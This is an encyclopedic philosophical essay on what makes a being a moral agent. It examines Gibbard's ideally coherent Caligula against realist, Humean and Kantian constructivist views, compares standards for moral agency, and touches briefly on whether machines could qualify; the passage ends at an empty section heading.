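# Criteria for moral agency and the exclusion of ideally coherent agents

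## Moral agents, ideal coherence and the case of Caligula

A moral agent is a being that is subject to moral requirements and that others can hold responsible for following or breaking them. Nearly all adult humans are moral agents. Philosophers use the term to distinguish beings that can do wrong from those that can only cause harm, but they disagree about what makes a being a moral agent. Some say it is the ability to reason, while others say it is sympathy or an understanding of right and wrong. Much of the dispute concerns borderline cases, such as young children and more intelligent animals.

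A stranger case comes from metaethics, which studies what moral claims are about and what could make them true. An imaginary man has all his facts straight, never contradicts himself, and judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. Some theories of morality seem to give no grounds for calling him mistaken. One defense of those theories is that he is not a moral agent, so the requirement he ignores never applied to him.

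### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is anything that acts for a purpose. A dog that digs under a fence to reach the neighbour's compost heap is an agent because it acts to get something it wants, but few people would think it guilty of trespass. Moral agency is more demanding. A motorist who scrapes a parked car and drives off is a moral agent. She ought to have left a note, and the car's owner can fairly resent her for not doing so. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. A newborn baby is the usual example, since anyone who neglects it wrongs the baby and not merely its parents.

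A being can belong to several of these groups, and the motorist belongs to all of them. The dog is an agent and, on most views, a moral patient, while the baby is a moral patient but hardly an agent yet.

Calling someone a moral agent does not imply praise. A murderer is normally a moral agent, which is why it makes sense to blame him. A being can also matter morally without being a moral agent. If the imaginary torturer turned out not to be one, it could still be wrong to torture him.

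### Reasons and standpoints

Philosophers in this debate mostly put their questions in terms of reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude. Black ice on the road is a normative reason for a driver to slow down, even if she has not seen it and feels no urge to brake. What moves a person to act can be something else. A man who cuts his brother out of his will over an insult he has misremembered has a motive, but he may have no normative reason to do so.

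In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) adds that a normative reason is always a reason for somebody. For example, when a Prince song comes on, one listener may have reason to turn up the volume while another has none. On the theory he defends, to know which reasons a person has, one must look at her standpoint, the full set of her judgements about what counts in favour of what.

A person can be wrong about her own standpoint. Hopster's example is Laura, who thinks she has reason to order bluefin tuna but does not know that the species is endangered. Once she finds out, she agrees that she has reason to order something else. In a variant, she knows that the species is endangered and accepts that nobody should order endangered species, but fails to connect the two when she orders. In both cases, Laura is mistaken by her own standards. Hopster also includes failures of imagination,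 since someone who values thinking up alternatives may overlook a reason because a possibility did not occur to her.

An agent is ideally coherent when her standpoint contains no inconsistency and no error about non-normative facts (such as what hurts or which species are dying out), and when she has recognised everything that follows from it. We can roughly test what follows from a standpoint by asking what the agent would judge if she were ideally coherent, but the test is not exact because "follows from" covers more here than formal deduction. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, attribute some of the uncertainty about theories of this type to the lack of a clear account of what "reason" and "ought" mean in them, and try to supply one for "ought".

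Hopster expects ideal coherence to be rare among human beings, who rely on rules of thumb and seldom have all the facts. The definition of ideal coherence concerns how judgements fit with each other and with the facts, and contains nothing about kindness or cruelty. One of the main points in dispute is whether full coherence would still bring some moral content with it.

### Realists, antirealists and constructivists

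In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* divides the field by a secular version of this question, which asks whether people take certain features of the world to be reasons because those features are reasons, or whether the features are reasons because people take them to be.

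Moral realists hold that the reasons are there already. On their view some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, much as the Earth goes round the Sun whatever anyone thinks about it. Antirealists hold that moral truths, if there are any, depend on the attitudes of agents. (Usage varies. Hopster notes that some authors call any view realist if it makes morality objective, while he keeps the word for views on which moral truth is independent of attitudes.)

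In this debate, constructivists are antirealists who think that what follows from a standpoint determines which judgements about reasons are correct. John Rawls brought the name into common use. He argued that the principles of justice are those that free and equal citizens would agree to if they did not know who they were or what they cared about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory limited to justice in this way is compatible with realism about reasons in general. The constructivists for whom the imaginary torturer is a problem make a broader claim about every reason for action that anybody has.

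Constructivists disagree about whether every agent's standpoint yields the same reasons. Humean constructivists, most prominently the philosopher Sharon Street, hold that an agent's reasons follow from that agent's own standpoint, so two people who start from very different values may each become perfectly coherent and still have different reasons. Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, hold that moral requirements follow from agency itself, and therefore from every agent's standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* reports that philosophers regard the Kantian version as the most ambitious form of the theory because, if it succeeds, moral obligations bind all rational beings, whatever their interests or desires.

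### Gibbard's Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard introduced the torturer, whom he named Caligula, in a 1999 article on Korsgaard's lectures. Caligula is ideally coherent and judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. Hopster explains that this coherence includes being fully aware that torture causes pain, knowing that other people will condemn and punish him, and being able to think of many other ways to amuse himself. Caligula takes all this into account and still judges that he has most reason to torture.

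The Roman emperor is a poor example of Gibbard's Caligula, who makes no mistake by his own standards. The emperor had a reputation for killing on a whim, but, as Hopster remarks, nothing suggests that he was especially reflective or well informed, and he may well have been making a mistake by his own standards.

Gibbard includes that stipulation because real torturers may also be mistaken about facts or logic. One may believe, falsely, that his victims feel very little. Another may pride himself on his honour without noticing that his conduct is dishonourable by the standards he applies to everyone else. Realists and antirealists can both say that these men are wrong about their reasons, so neither case helps anyone choose between the two theories. Gibbard's Caligula makes no factual or logical mistakes, which leaves only his values to criticise. If he is still wrong about his reasons, his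 mistake is of a different kind, and philosophers can ask directly whether such a mistake is possible.

Descriptions of the case differ in strength. In a weak version, Caligula merely has some reason to torture, and he might have a better reason to refrain, just as a man without a coat has some reason to steal one but may still be obligated not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger version, in which Caligula values torturing others for fun above all else and, if Humean constructivism is right, may have no reason not to do it. The case challenges a theory only if nothing in Caligula's standpoint supports the requirement not to torture.

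### Parfit's man and his Tuesdays

An older example raises a similar problem without a victim. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. Given the choice, he schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday rather than a much milder one for Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the pain will be his and will hurt as much as it would on any other day. Parfit still thought the man irrational, because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

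It is surprisingly hard to describe the man so that he makes no mistakes and the example has no other complications. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that replies to Street, considers several versions of the story. In one, the man's indifference lapses at midnight, so on Tuesday morning he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday. His earlier and later selves then conflict, almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week. In another version, which Street also describes, he stays indifferent during Tuesday itself and feels its pains with the detachment of a monk who ignores hot coals. He seems much saner, but perhaps only because he no longer really suffers on Tuesdays. In a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain.

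The post recommends a purer version, in which the man's psychology is the same all week and pain feels equally bad every day, yet he discounts pain that will fall on a Tuesday. One can test for this attitude by offering someone a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday that he will mistake for a Wednesday and moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday. A man who genuinely has the attitude chooses the intense suffering on Tuesday.

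The Caligula example needs the same precautions. If his victims secretly felt nothing, or if he had only a dim idea of what pain is like, he would no longer be judging in favour of torture as everyone else understands it. Street uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for figures like these, who are ideally coherent but hold values that most people find bizarre or abhorrent. Parfit's man raises a question about prudence, since he is the one who suffers from his choices, while Caligula raises the corresponding question about morality, and with it the question of who counts as a moral agent.

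### Four claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty comes down to four claims.

1. The requirement not to torture people for fun binds every moral agent.
2. A requirement binds an agent only if it follows from that agent's standpoint.
3. An ideally coherent Caligula, from whose standpoint the requirement not to torture people for fun does not follow, is possible.
4. Such a Caligula would be a moral agent.

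"Binds" must have the same meaning in all four claims. In a weak sense, a golf club's dress code binds a member simply because he is a member, even if he has no reason to care about it. The four claims use a stronger sense, in which a requirement binds an agent only if the agent has a normative reason to comply. If claim 1 used the weak sense and claim 2 the strong one, they would concern different things and could not conflict.

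Claim 1 also does not follow from the definition of a moral agent. A being might be subject to some moral requirements, such as the requirement to keep its promises, but not to the one in claim 1.

Claim 3 allows a situation in which the ideally coherent Caligula exists. By claim 4, he is a moral agent in that situation. By claim 1, the requirement not to torture people for fun binds every moral agent, so it binds him. By claim 2, it can bind him only if it follows from his standpoint, so it must follow from his standpoint. But by claim 3 it does not, so the claims contradict each other.

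The argument works even if no such man has ever lived, as long as claims 1, 2 and 4 cover possible agents as well as actual ones. Philosophers on all sides normally intend them that way. Someone who restricted claim 1 to actual human beings would avoid the contradiction, but would leave open whether the requirement binds Caligula.

Any three of the claims are consistent with one another, but together they imply that the fourth is false. Claims 1, 2 and 3, for instance, imply that Caligula is not a moral agent. Avoiding the contradiction therefore requires giving up at least one claim, and each of the four has opponents. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog summary of an article by Street, sets out what Humeans, realists and Kantians say about the case. Hopster suggests not counting Caligula as a moral agent.

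| Who | Claim they give up | Their verdict on Caligula |
|---|---|---|
| Humean constructivists | 1 | He is a moral agent, and the requirement does not bind him. |
| Realists | 2 | The requirement binds him although nothing in his standpoint supports it. He is coherent and mistaken. |
| Kantian constructivists | 3 | He is impossible. A cruel man who became fully coherent would find that the requirement follows from his own standpoint. |
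| Those who exclude him | 4 | He is possible but is not a moral agent, so a requirement on all moral agents does not cover him. |

The table is simplified. Kantian constructivists accept that cruel people exist and that some of them are clever and well informed, but they deny that anyone could be both cruel in Caligula's way and ideally coherent. Humean constructivists reject claim 1, but so do error theorists, who hold that affirmative moral judgements are systematically false. Hopster's exclusion of Caligula builds on Street's Humean constructivism and is not a separate school with its own theory of reasons. Like Street, Hopster accepts that a coherent agent with abhorrent values is possible.

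## Standards for counting as a moral agent

Whether claim 4 is right that an ideally coherent Caligula would be a moral agent depends on what it takes to be one. Philosophers have proposed several standards, and these do not all describe the same status. Semler (2025) compares some of the definitions in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Vinit Haksar defines moral agents as those whom people expect to meet the demands of morality, and adds that they have duties, are accountable and are open to praise and blame. Gary Watson defines them as beings that can act competently in moral matters. Semler points out that someone can have some of these features without the others. A four-year-old girl, for instance, may already have a duty not to bite her brother, although nobody would put her on trial for biting him.

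The scheme in Nailer's *Moral Agency* (2022) helps to explain the differences between standards. In this scheme, an account of moral agency picks out certain abilities, the actions those abilities make possible, and the responses those actions justify. Punishment is harsher than disapproval, so a philosopher with punishment in mind will usually require more abilities. Two standards can therefore give opposite verdicts on a toddler without contradicting each other. In Caligula's case, the question is whether he is subject to the requirement not to torture, and whether other people can hold him responsible for ignoring it. A standard that bears on neither point does not help to answer this question, even if he easily meets it.

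### Free choice and knowledge of right and wrong

On the account that the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma reports as standard, something is a moral agent if and only if it can choose its acts freely and knows right from wrong. To choose freely, an agent must at least be the direct cause of what it does. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, and he smashes a window, he has not freely chosen to smash it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* says that most theorists of responsibility accept a similar pair of conditions, control and knowledge.

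Himma divides knowledge of right and wrong into several abilities. A moral agent has concepts such as "good", "wrong" and "permissible". It grasps basic moral principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it. It can tell which facts make a rule relevant, so it sees that the rule against harming people is relevant when someone points a loaded gun at a person's head and pulls the trigger. It can also apply rules correctly in clear cases, for example by working out that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone.

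Moral agents must meet these requirements because they are accountable. Moral standards are supposed to guide their behaviour, and other people evaluate it by the same standards. Someone who cannot understand the standards cannot use them as a guide. Himma appeals to the practice of not punishing people whose psychosis prevents them from understanding the moral character of what they do. Dogs also fall short, since they act but do not deliberate about reasons. Children meet the standard gradually, as they learn the concepts and the rules.

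Caligula appears to meet this standard. He chooses to torture and has not been drugged. (Ideal coherence concerns judgement, not self-control, so one could imagine a coherent Caligula who tortures under an irresistible compulsion. But he would have an ordinary excuse, and the example would no longer be interesting.) He also knows that torture falls under the rule against harming people, because he makes no factual mistakes, including about other people's moral rules.

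The one doubt is whether Caligula "grasps" the principle against harming people. He does if grasping a principle means understanding it, but not if it means accepting it. Himma's list reads more naturally as a list of skills in understanding and using rules, and people can be skilled with rules they reject, as when an atheist is an authority on canon law.

### Responsiveness to moral reasons

In "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson argued that to understand responsibility one must look at resentment, gratitude and similar feelings that people have towards one another, which he called reactive attitudes. When people drop their resentment because an act was an accident, they conclude that the person meant no harm, but they still regard him as a moral agent. In other cases they suspend reactive attitudes towards someone altogether because he is too young or too disturbed, and these exemptions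 mark the boundary of moral agency.

Strawson did not explain what capacity the exempted people lack. Russell (2004) reports in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense* that critics objected that a community might resent the wrong people. Holding mentally incompetent people responsible does not show that they are responsible. An account of the missing capacity would give people a standard for checking their attitudes.

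The most influential proposal comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a responsible agent can recognise reasons and react to them. In *My Way Precis*, Fischer finds the proposal appealing partly because he thinks our standing as responsible agents should not depend on what theoretical physicists conclude. People would still recognise and react to reasons even if physicists showed that the laws of nature determine every event.

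It is hard to say how responsive to reasons an agent must be. If he had to respond to every sufficient reason, a man who took a third slice of cake against his better judgement would not be responsible for taking it. If responding to one reason in one imaginable situation were enough, the standard would include people whose behaviour makes very little sense. Suppose a shoplifter would put the goods back if the sales assistant wore a green hat, but would ignore every other reason not to steal. Responding to that one reason hardly seems to make him responsible. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, which also discusses a shoplifter, reports that Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

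Their solution treats the two abilities differently. An agent must recognise reasons in a regular pattern, but, as Russell explains, reasons need only have guided his conduct on occasion. This leaves weak-willed people responsible, since they know what they ought to do. It excludes infants and anyone whose grasp of reasons is too erratic.

Fischer and Ravizza add a condition about the agent's history. A child takes ownership of her dispositions by coming to believe, based on evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people can fairly praise or resent her for them. If a hypnotist installed someone's dispositions overnight, that person does not own them. Russell objects that Fischer and Ravizza never explain what separates an appropriate history from manipulation. Whatever the answer, Caligula could have an ordinary history, since the example leaves open how he acquired his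 values.

Philosophers also disagree about which reasons an agent must be able to respond to in order to be responsible. Litton's *Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes two camps. One holds that a general capacity for practical reasoning is enough, and the other also requires a capacity to grasp and respond to distinctly moral reasons. According to Glenn, Focquaert and Raine (2015), Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires responsiveness to both prudential and moral reasons. A man who cared only about his own safety would therefore not meet this requirement, however carefully he planned.

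R. Jay Wallace also requires a grasp of moral reasons, together with the power to govern one's conduct by them. He calls this combined capacity reflective self-control and derives the requirement from fairness. In a passage that First Things' *Feeling Good* quotes, Wallace proposes to find the conditions of responsibility by asking when it would be fair to hold someone responsible. It seems unfair to blame a person for ignoring a demand he could not have understood or obeyed. Wallace does not require a moral agent to be capable of resentment or guilt, so, as Russell notes, someone could be a responsible agent on Wallace's theory and be unable to hold anybody responsible, including himself.

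If moral agency requires only general practical reasoning, Caligula qualifies, because he deliberates well and acts on his conclusions. If it requires responding to moral reasons, the answer is less clear. Semler divides this capacity more finely than Fischer and Ravizza do, requiring an agent to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons, and adjust his conduct accordingly. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will hurt no one. He might notice that the bystander would be injured without treating that as a reason against the short route. Caligula notices that his victims are in pain but does not treat their pain as a reason to stop, and he may even treat it as a reason to carry on.

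### Good will and ill will

Nomy Arpaly bases praise and blame on the quality of will behind an action, and Nailer develops this theory into a standard for moral agency. A moral agent in the basic sense is someone who can act from good or ill will. Nailer explains this as the ability to have desires with moral content, meaning desires about other people's welfare, their autonomy or fairness towards them. He argues that all of these involve other people's mental states, so a basic moral agent must be able to have desires about what another being feels, believes or wants.

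Small children and a few animals can meet this standard. Nailer tentatively concludes that basic moral agency develops at around 18 months, and takes pretend play and the ability to recognise oneself in a mirror as signs of the mental abilities it requires. His stricter status, flexible moral agency, requires the ability to guide one's behaviour by moral reasons, justify what one does and try to become a better person. Children reach it at about three and a half at the earliest, and he thinks no other animals do.

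Nailer can set a low standard for basic moral agency because he attaches only a mild response to it. That response is blame, in the sense of a negative attitude towards the agent that need not lead to punishment. Even so, anyone who thinks every moral agent is bound by the requirement not to torture people for fun may be reluctant to use a standard that includes toddlers. A child of 18 months can want her brother to cry, but it is odd to say that she has a normative reason to comply with a requirement she cannot yet understand.

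Caligula easily meets the basic standard. He wants his victims to suffer and would not enjoy torturing a mannequin. Ill will is enough to meet the standard, so his complete lack of good will towards them does not disqualify him. Nailer's stricter standard is harder to apply because it includes guidance by moral reasons.

### Acting from the moral law

Kant held that a moral agent must be able to act from the moral law, which means doing what is right because it is right, whatever else the agent wants. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price, even a child, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper's outward conduct meets the requirements of duty, but he acts for profit and not from the moral law.

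The standard reflects Kant's view that moral requirements do not depend on anyone's wishes. Larmore contrasts moral demands with reasons that apply to people only because they care about some end. A man who wants to catch a train has a reason to hurry, but he loses that reason if he decides to stay at home. If moral requirements apply whatever a person cares about, it is natural to think that a moral agent must be able to comply with them whatever it cares about.

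An animal that acts only on impulse falls short of this standard. So does an egoist who can follow moral rules only when doing so benefits him, even if it always does and he never breaks one. A corporation or robot could be set up to obey moral rules without fail, but it would still be doubtful whether it obeyed them because doing so was right.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant imagines a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest man. The man may not dare to say what he would do, but he will admit that he could refuse. According to Kant, he judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to. This argument does not settle Caligula's case, since Caligula does not judge that he ought to stop. Kant's followers may reply that no rational agent could be unaware of what they ought to do, but that would deny claim 3, that a coherent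 Caligula is possible.

### Consciousness

None of the standards so far mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks that the capacities for free choice and for knowledge of right and wrong both presuppose phenomenal consciousness, or inner experience, such as the feeling of pain. He argues that holding a being accountable through praise, reward, censure or punishment is rational only if it can have experiences like pride and shame. On his view, scolding a calculator would be pointless even if the calculator were far more sophisticated.

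Semler argues that moral agency requires access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A being has access consciousness if information is available to it for reasoning, memory and other mental processes. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly like a human but has no experiences, would have access consciousness. Suppose such a zombie hurts someone, knows that it acted wrongly, can explain why, and offers compensation. Semler sees no reason why its lack of experience should prevent others from holding it responsible.

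Semler argues that each capacity needed for moral agency can exist without experience. For example, Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything in particular, but it still leads her to take her passport to Zurich. A being that had never felt pain could learn that those in pain want it to stop and that causing it is bad. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Semler thinks these are abilities to reason and do not depend on feeling anything.

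Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must have experienced some pleasure and pain, even if not every kind. Semler replies that limited experience is a poor guide to what others go through. Someone who has been sad does not necessarily understand depression, and people can see that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what it is like to be one. Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Semler claims mainly to have shifted the burden of proof.

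Semler does not fully answer Himma's point about pride and shame. Semler concedes that praise meant to make an agent happy would be inappropriate for a being that cannot be happy, but holds that the being could still be praiseworthy. This reply is enough if accountability only means deserving a good or bad evaluation, but Himma's argument keeps much of its force if accountability also involves being a suitable target for punishment.

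Another argument against requiring consciousness is that people are good at telling who is a moral agent, although they cannot check who is conscious. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, considers the objections that people may well know that other humans are conscious and that a concept can have conditions that are hard to verify. Gudmunsen responds by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish.

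The dispute makes no difference to Caligula, who is human and feels pleasure, but it matters more for machines. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) suggests that a future system without consciousness might be a moral agent in a limited sense. The paper also holds that a moral patient must be conscious, so such a system could have duties to people who had no duties to it.

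### Functional standards for machines

Some philosophers have proposed standards that avoid questions about the mind. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) count something as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can act without constant outside direction, and adapts its behaviour. If it causes harm beyond a certain threshold, observers can judge its actions morally bad. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on their work and counts a robot as a moral agent if it meets three conditions. It must be free of direct control by anyone else, its behaviour must be so complex that observers have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm, and they must be able to make sense of that behaviour only by assuming that the robot has a responsibility to some other moral agent. A robot nurse that met these conditions would be a moral agent, even if its beliefs and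 intentions were merely apparent. Sullins did not think that anyone had yet built one.

Semler calls such accounts highly revisionary. Formosa and colleagues report that Floridi and Sanders would extend moral agency to animals and even to legal and ecological systems. Formosa and colleagues set a stricter standard. They observe that a toaster's warning light may reflect its designer's concern for safety, but the toaster has not decided that users ought to know. They argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because programmers and training set their goals, and because the systems cannot critically revise their own values. They also describe language models as unable to adapt to new contexts, a claim that technical progress could overturn. Their argument about the source of a system's goals does not depend on performance, but Sullins answers a similar objection to robots by pointing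 out that culture, education and brain chemistry shape human goals too.

Caligula easily meets Floridi and Sanders's standard. This does little to support claim 4 in the relevant sense, because a lake could also meet the standard, and nobody thinks a lake has normative reasons. Sullins's third question is harder for him, because he might fail it if he recognised no responsibility to anyone, though he would pass if he felt bound to pay his debts.

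### Verdicts on Caligula

| Standard | Who or what falls short | Does Caligula meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice and knowledge of right and wrong | Dogs, infants, people with severe psychosis | Yes, unless knowing a principle includes accepting it |
| Responsiveness to reasons in general | Infants, people with very erratic responses | Yes |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | Also people who can respond only to self-interest | Depends on the meaning of "capacity" |
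| Good or ill will | Babies, most animals | Yes |
| Acting from the moral law | Animals, egoists who can obey only when it pays | Depends on the meaning of "capacity" |
| Consciousness (a necessary condition only) | Philosophical zombies, machines without experience | Yes |
| Floridi and Sanders's functional standard | Things that cannot act independently or adapt | Yes |
| Sullins's functional standard | Remote-controlled robots, bacteria | Yes, if he recognises a responsibility to someone |

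Most of the standards count Caligula as a moral agent. The best support for excluding him comes from those that mention moral reasons or the moral law. Even under these, whether he is excluded depends on whether the capacity to respond to moral reasons is the ability to understand them or to be moved by them.

### Understanding moral reasons and being moved by them

Russell illustrates the difference with two imaginary people. Jill is intelligent, can identify dangerous situations, and can predict how other people will react to them, but she cannot feel fear. Jack has the same sort of deficiency with morality. He recognises moral norms, can follow them, and knows what will happen if he breaks them, but breaches do not affect him emotionally.

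If understanding is enough, Jack has the capacity. Russell thinks a responsible agent must be able to feel moral sentiments as well as understand them, because a person without them is less sensitive to moral considerations and less motivated to act on them. Ishtiyaque Haji disagrees, and argues that someone who cannot hold himself or others responsible can still have all the freedom and knowledge that responsibility requires. Semler also rejects the requirement of feeling, since a desire to do what is right could move an agent without any emotion.

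Jack lacks certain feelings, whereas the description of Caligula concerns his judgements. Caligula might feel pity when a victim begs for mercy, and dismiss it as a dieter dismisses hunger. We therefore have to distinguish between understanding a moral reason, treating it as a reason oneself, and being moved by it. Caligula understands why other people think that pain is a reason to stop, probably better than most since he has all the facts, but he does not treat it as a reason himself.

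If responsiveness to moral reasons requires only understanding them, Caligula meets that standard. He may also meet Kant's standard, if the capacity to act from the moral law involves only understanding it. But that is a weak reading of Kant. The egoistic shopkeeper could fully understand the moral law and still be unable to act for its sake.

The more demanding reading requires an agent to be able to treat moral considerations as reasons and be moved by them. Caligula does not do this when he tortures, but a person can have a capacity without using it, as a woman who speaks French keeps that ability during a year in Japan. Many wrongdoers seem to have such an unused capacity. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, discusses Susan Wolf's view that responsible people are able to do the right thing for the right reasons. His example is a man whose upbringing has made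 him a racist. In a sense the man is unable to think of anti-racist arguments, but an appeal to fairness or compassion might still move him. Williams concludes that it is hard to judge who has a moral ability.

Caligula's ideal coherence removes much of this uncertainty. If the requirement not to torture does not follow from his standpoint, no argument from anything he accepts could lead him to it. A bereavement or a blow to the head might still change him, but being changeable in this way is not a capacity to respond to reasons. He lacks that capacity if having it means being able to reason his way to the requirement, but he may have it if an occasional pang of pity is enough, because coherence does not rule out feelings that conflict with his judgements.

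A further question is which moral reasons Caligula has to respond to. As described, he has no objection to torturing people for fun, but he might still keep his promises because he thinks he owes it to people, and divide his winnings fairly among his friends. He would then be responding to some moral reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza would have to decide whether he recognises enough of them to form a regular pattern, or whether his blindness to pain is too strange a gap. A Caligula who saw no moral consideration as a reason would be much easier to exclude. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) uses psychopathy to argue that the ability to recognise reasons divides into at least two systems, so someone might respond well to reasons of one kind and badly to those of another.

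Whether Caligula counts as a moral agent also depends on which reasons he has. If realists are right that his victim's pain is a reason for him to stop, and he cannot recognize it as one, the more demanding reading excludes him from moral agency. A realist who wants to call him a moral agent in error therefore does better to say that understanding is enough. If Humean constructivists are right, he has overlooked nothing and may well respond to every reason he has. To exclude him, they would have to judge him by what other people treat as reasons, and explain why other people's judgements should decide whether he is a moral agent.

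## The view that Caligula is a moral agent with reasons of his own

Humean constructivists can accept Caligula as a moral agent and give up claim 1, that the requirement not to torture people for fun binds every moral agent. Sharon Street takes this option and holds that Caligula's values give him reason to torture. Few people accept this conclusion happily, but Street reaches it by applying the same theory that she applies to smokers, travellers and people with nut allergies.

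### How values give rise to reasons

Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's definition of a reason. What makes a fact a reason for someone to do something is that the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. If a woman smells gas in her kitchen, the smell is a reason for her to open the window because the judgement that it is one stands up when she checks it against the other things she values, such as staying alive.

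Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, describes the theory as a procedure that takes an agent's standpoint and the non-normative facts as inputs and yields the agent's reasons. He compares it to an example from Rawls. If gamblers make a series of fair bets, the distribution of cash at the end of the night is fair, whatever it is, because no standard of fairness exists apart from the bets. Street likewise recognises no list of correct reasons against which to check the result. (She has a separate argument, based on evolution, against realists who think there is one.)

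Nobody has to carry out the procedure. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) argues that talk of procedures doesn't adequately define constructivism. She defines it instead by what follows from the practical standpoint, whether or not anyone works that out.

Some rules must determine what follows from an agent's values, but they cannot be normative truths that hold whatever anyone values, because according to the theory there are none. A rule that only kind values give people reasons would be such a truth. Street's solution is that the rules are constitutive of valuing, so someone who knowingly breaks them is not valuing at all. She compares this to the concept of a parent, since a person without children has not broken a rule of parenthood, because he is not a parent.

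One such rule concerns means and ends. Greif's example is Joe, who says he must be home before midnight. He knows that he can only get there by catching the last train, yet he says he has no reason to catch it. According to Street, Joe has not really judged that he must get home. Another rule forbids contradiction, so Joe cannot judge both that he has a reason to go home and that he has none.

Under the first rule, people can also have reasons they do not know about. Levy, in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, adapts an example of Street's in which a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately but does not realise that flying is the only way to arrive in time. She still has a reason to take a plane, because judging that she must get to Rome commits her to the necessary means, whatever they are.

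### Mistakes by one's own standards

Street illustrates the theory with two simple organisms. One values only its survival, and the other values only its death. Each comes upon a plant, and its reasons depend on what it values and what the plant would do to it.

| | The plant is poisonous | The plant is nutritious |
|---|---|---|
| Organism that values survival | Has a reason not to eat it | Has a reason to eat it |
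| Organism that values death | Has a reason to eat it | Has a reason not to eat it |

Suppose the plant is poisonous but both organisms believe it is nutritious. The first judges that it has a reason to eat the plant, and the second judges that it has a reason to leave it alone. Each is wrong about its reasons by its own standards, because the facts and its own value together support the opposite conclusion. But each organism has only one value and nothing else against which to assess it, so Street holds that the value is neither correct nor incorrect.

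An agent with many values can also misjudge how important one of them is to him. Street's example is Alex, who enjoys smoking and also values his long-term health. He judges that the pleasure is worth the risk. But he also thinks he has strong reasons to complete certain projects in his seventies, which will require good health. Even if he knows all the medical facts, he may be underestimating how important his health is to him.

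When judgements conflict, Street gives priority to the one that is more deeply the agent's own. Levy reports Street's example of a woman who judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chili and to lead a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Her judgement about a long life supports many of her other judgements and draws support from them, while little else in her life depends on the chili. She therefore has conclusive reason not to eat it.

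In the same way, the theory implies that a torturer who prides himself on his honour has reason to stop, even if he indignantly denies it.

### Caligula's reasons and everyone else's

Caligula has no such conflicting values. He values torturing people for fun above everything else, and he has the facts right. Under the rule about means and ends, he has a reason to acquire a dungeon, and he doesn't violate the rule against contradiction. Neither rule requires kindness. His judgement that he has reason to torture someone therefore withstands scrutiny from his own standpoint. Some philosophers argue that the concept of valuing contains more than Street allows, which would make Caligula impossible.

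The result depends on what else Caligula values. If torture is his only value, he resembles the organisms, and Street would not call the value itself correct, though it gives him reasons to do particular things. If he also admires ruthlessness and despises pity, those values support his taste for torture, and his judgement in favour of it is correct by his own standards.

Other people's reasons follow from their own standpoints. The victim has reason to escape, and almost everyone else has reason to help her. Street makes this point in a 2016 paper quoted in Maclure's *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* (2020). She accepts that some conceivable agents have reason to torture a young child for fun in front of its captive mother. But if the rest of us ever meet such agents, she says, we have reason to "band together against them, lock them up, and throw away the key".

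Other people can have reasons to stop Caligula even if he is not mistaken. A shepherd can protect his sheep without believing that the wolf is wrong to want to eat them. Unlike a wolf, Caligula understands threats and bargains. If torturing someone today would put him in prison, where he could no longer torture anyone, he has a reason to refrain. Laws and police can therefore change what he has reason to do, although they cannot give him a reason to care about his victims.

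It is less clear what a Humean means by calling Caligula a moral agent. Other moral requirements may bind him if they follow from his standpoint, but if none does, he fails half of the definition of a moral agent. Blaming him is also a problem, because blaming someone usually implies that he had reason to act differently, and Caligula had none. Humeans can fear him, hate him and imprison him, but they cannot blame him in this sense. Hopster departs from Street at this point and excludes Caligula from moral agency.

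### Picturing an eccentric accurately

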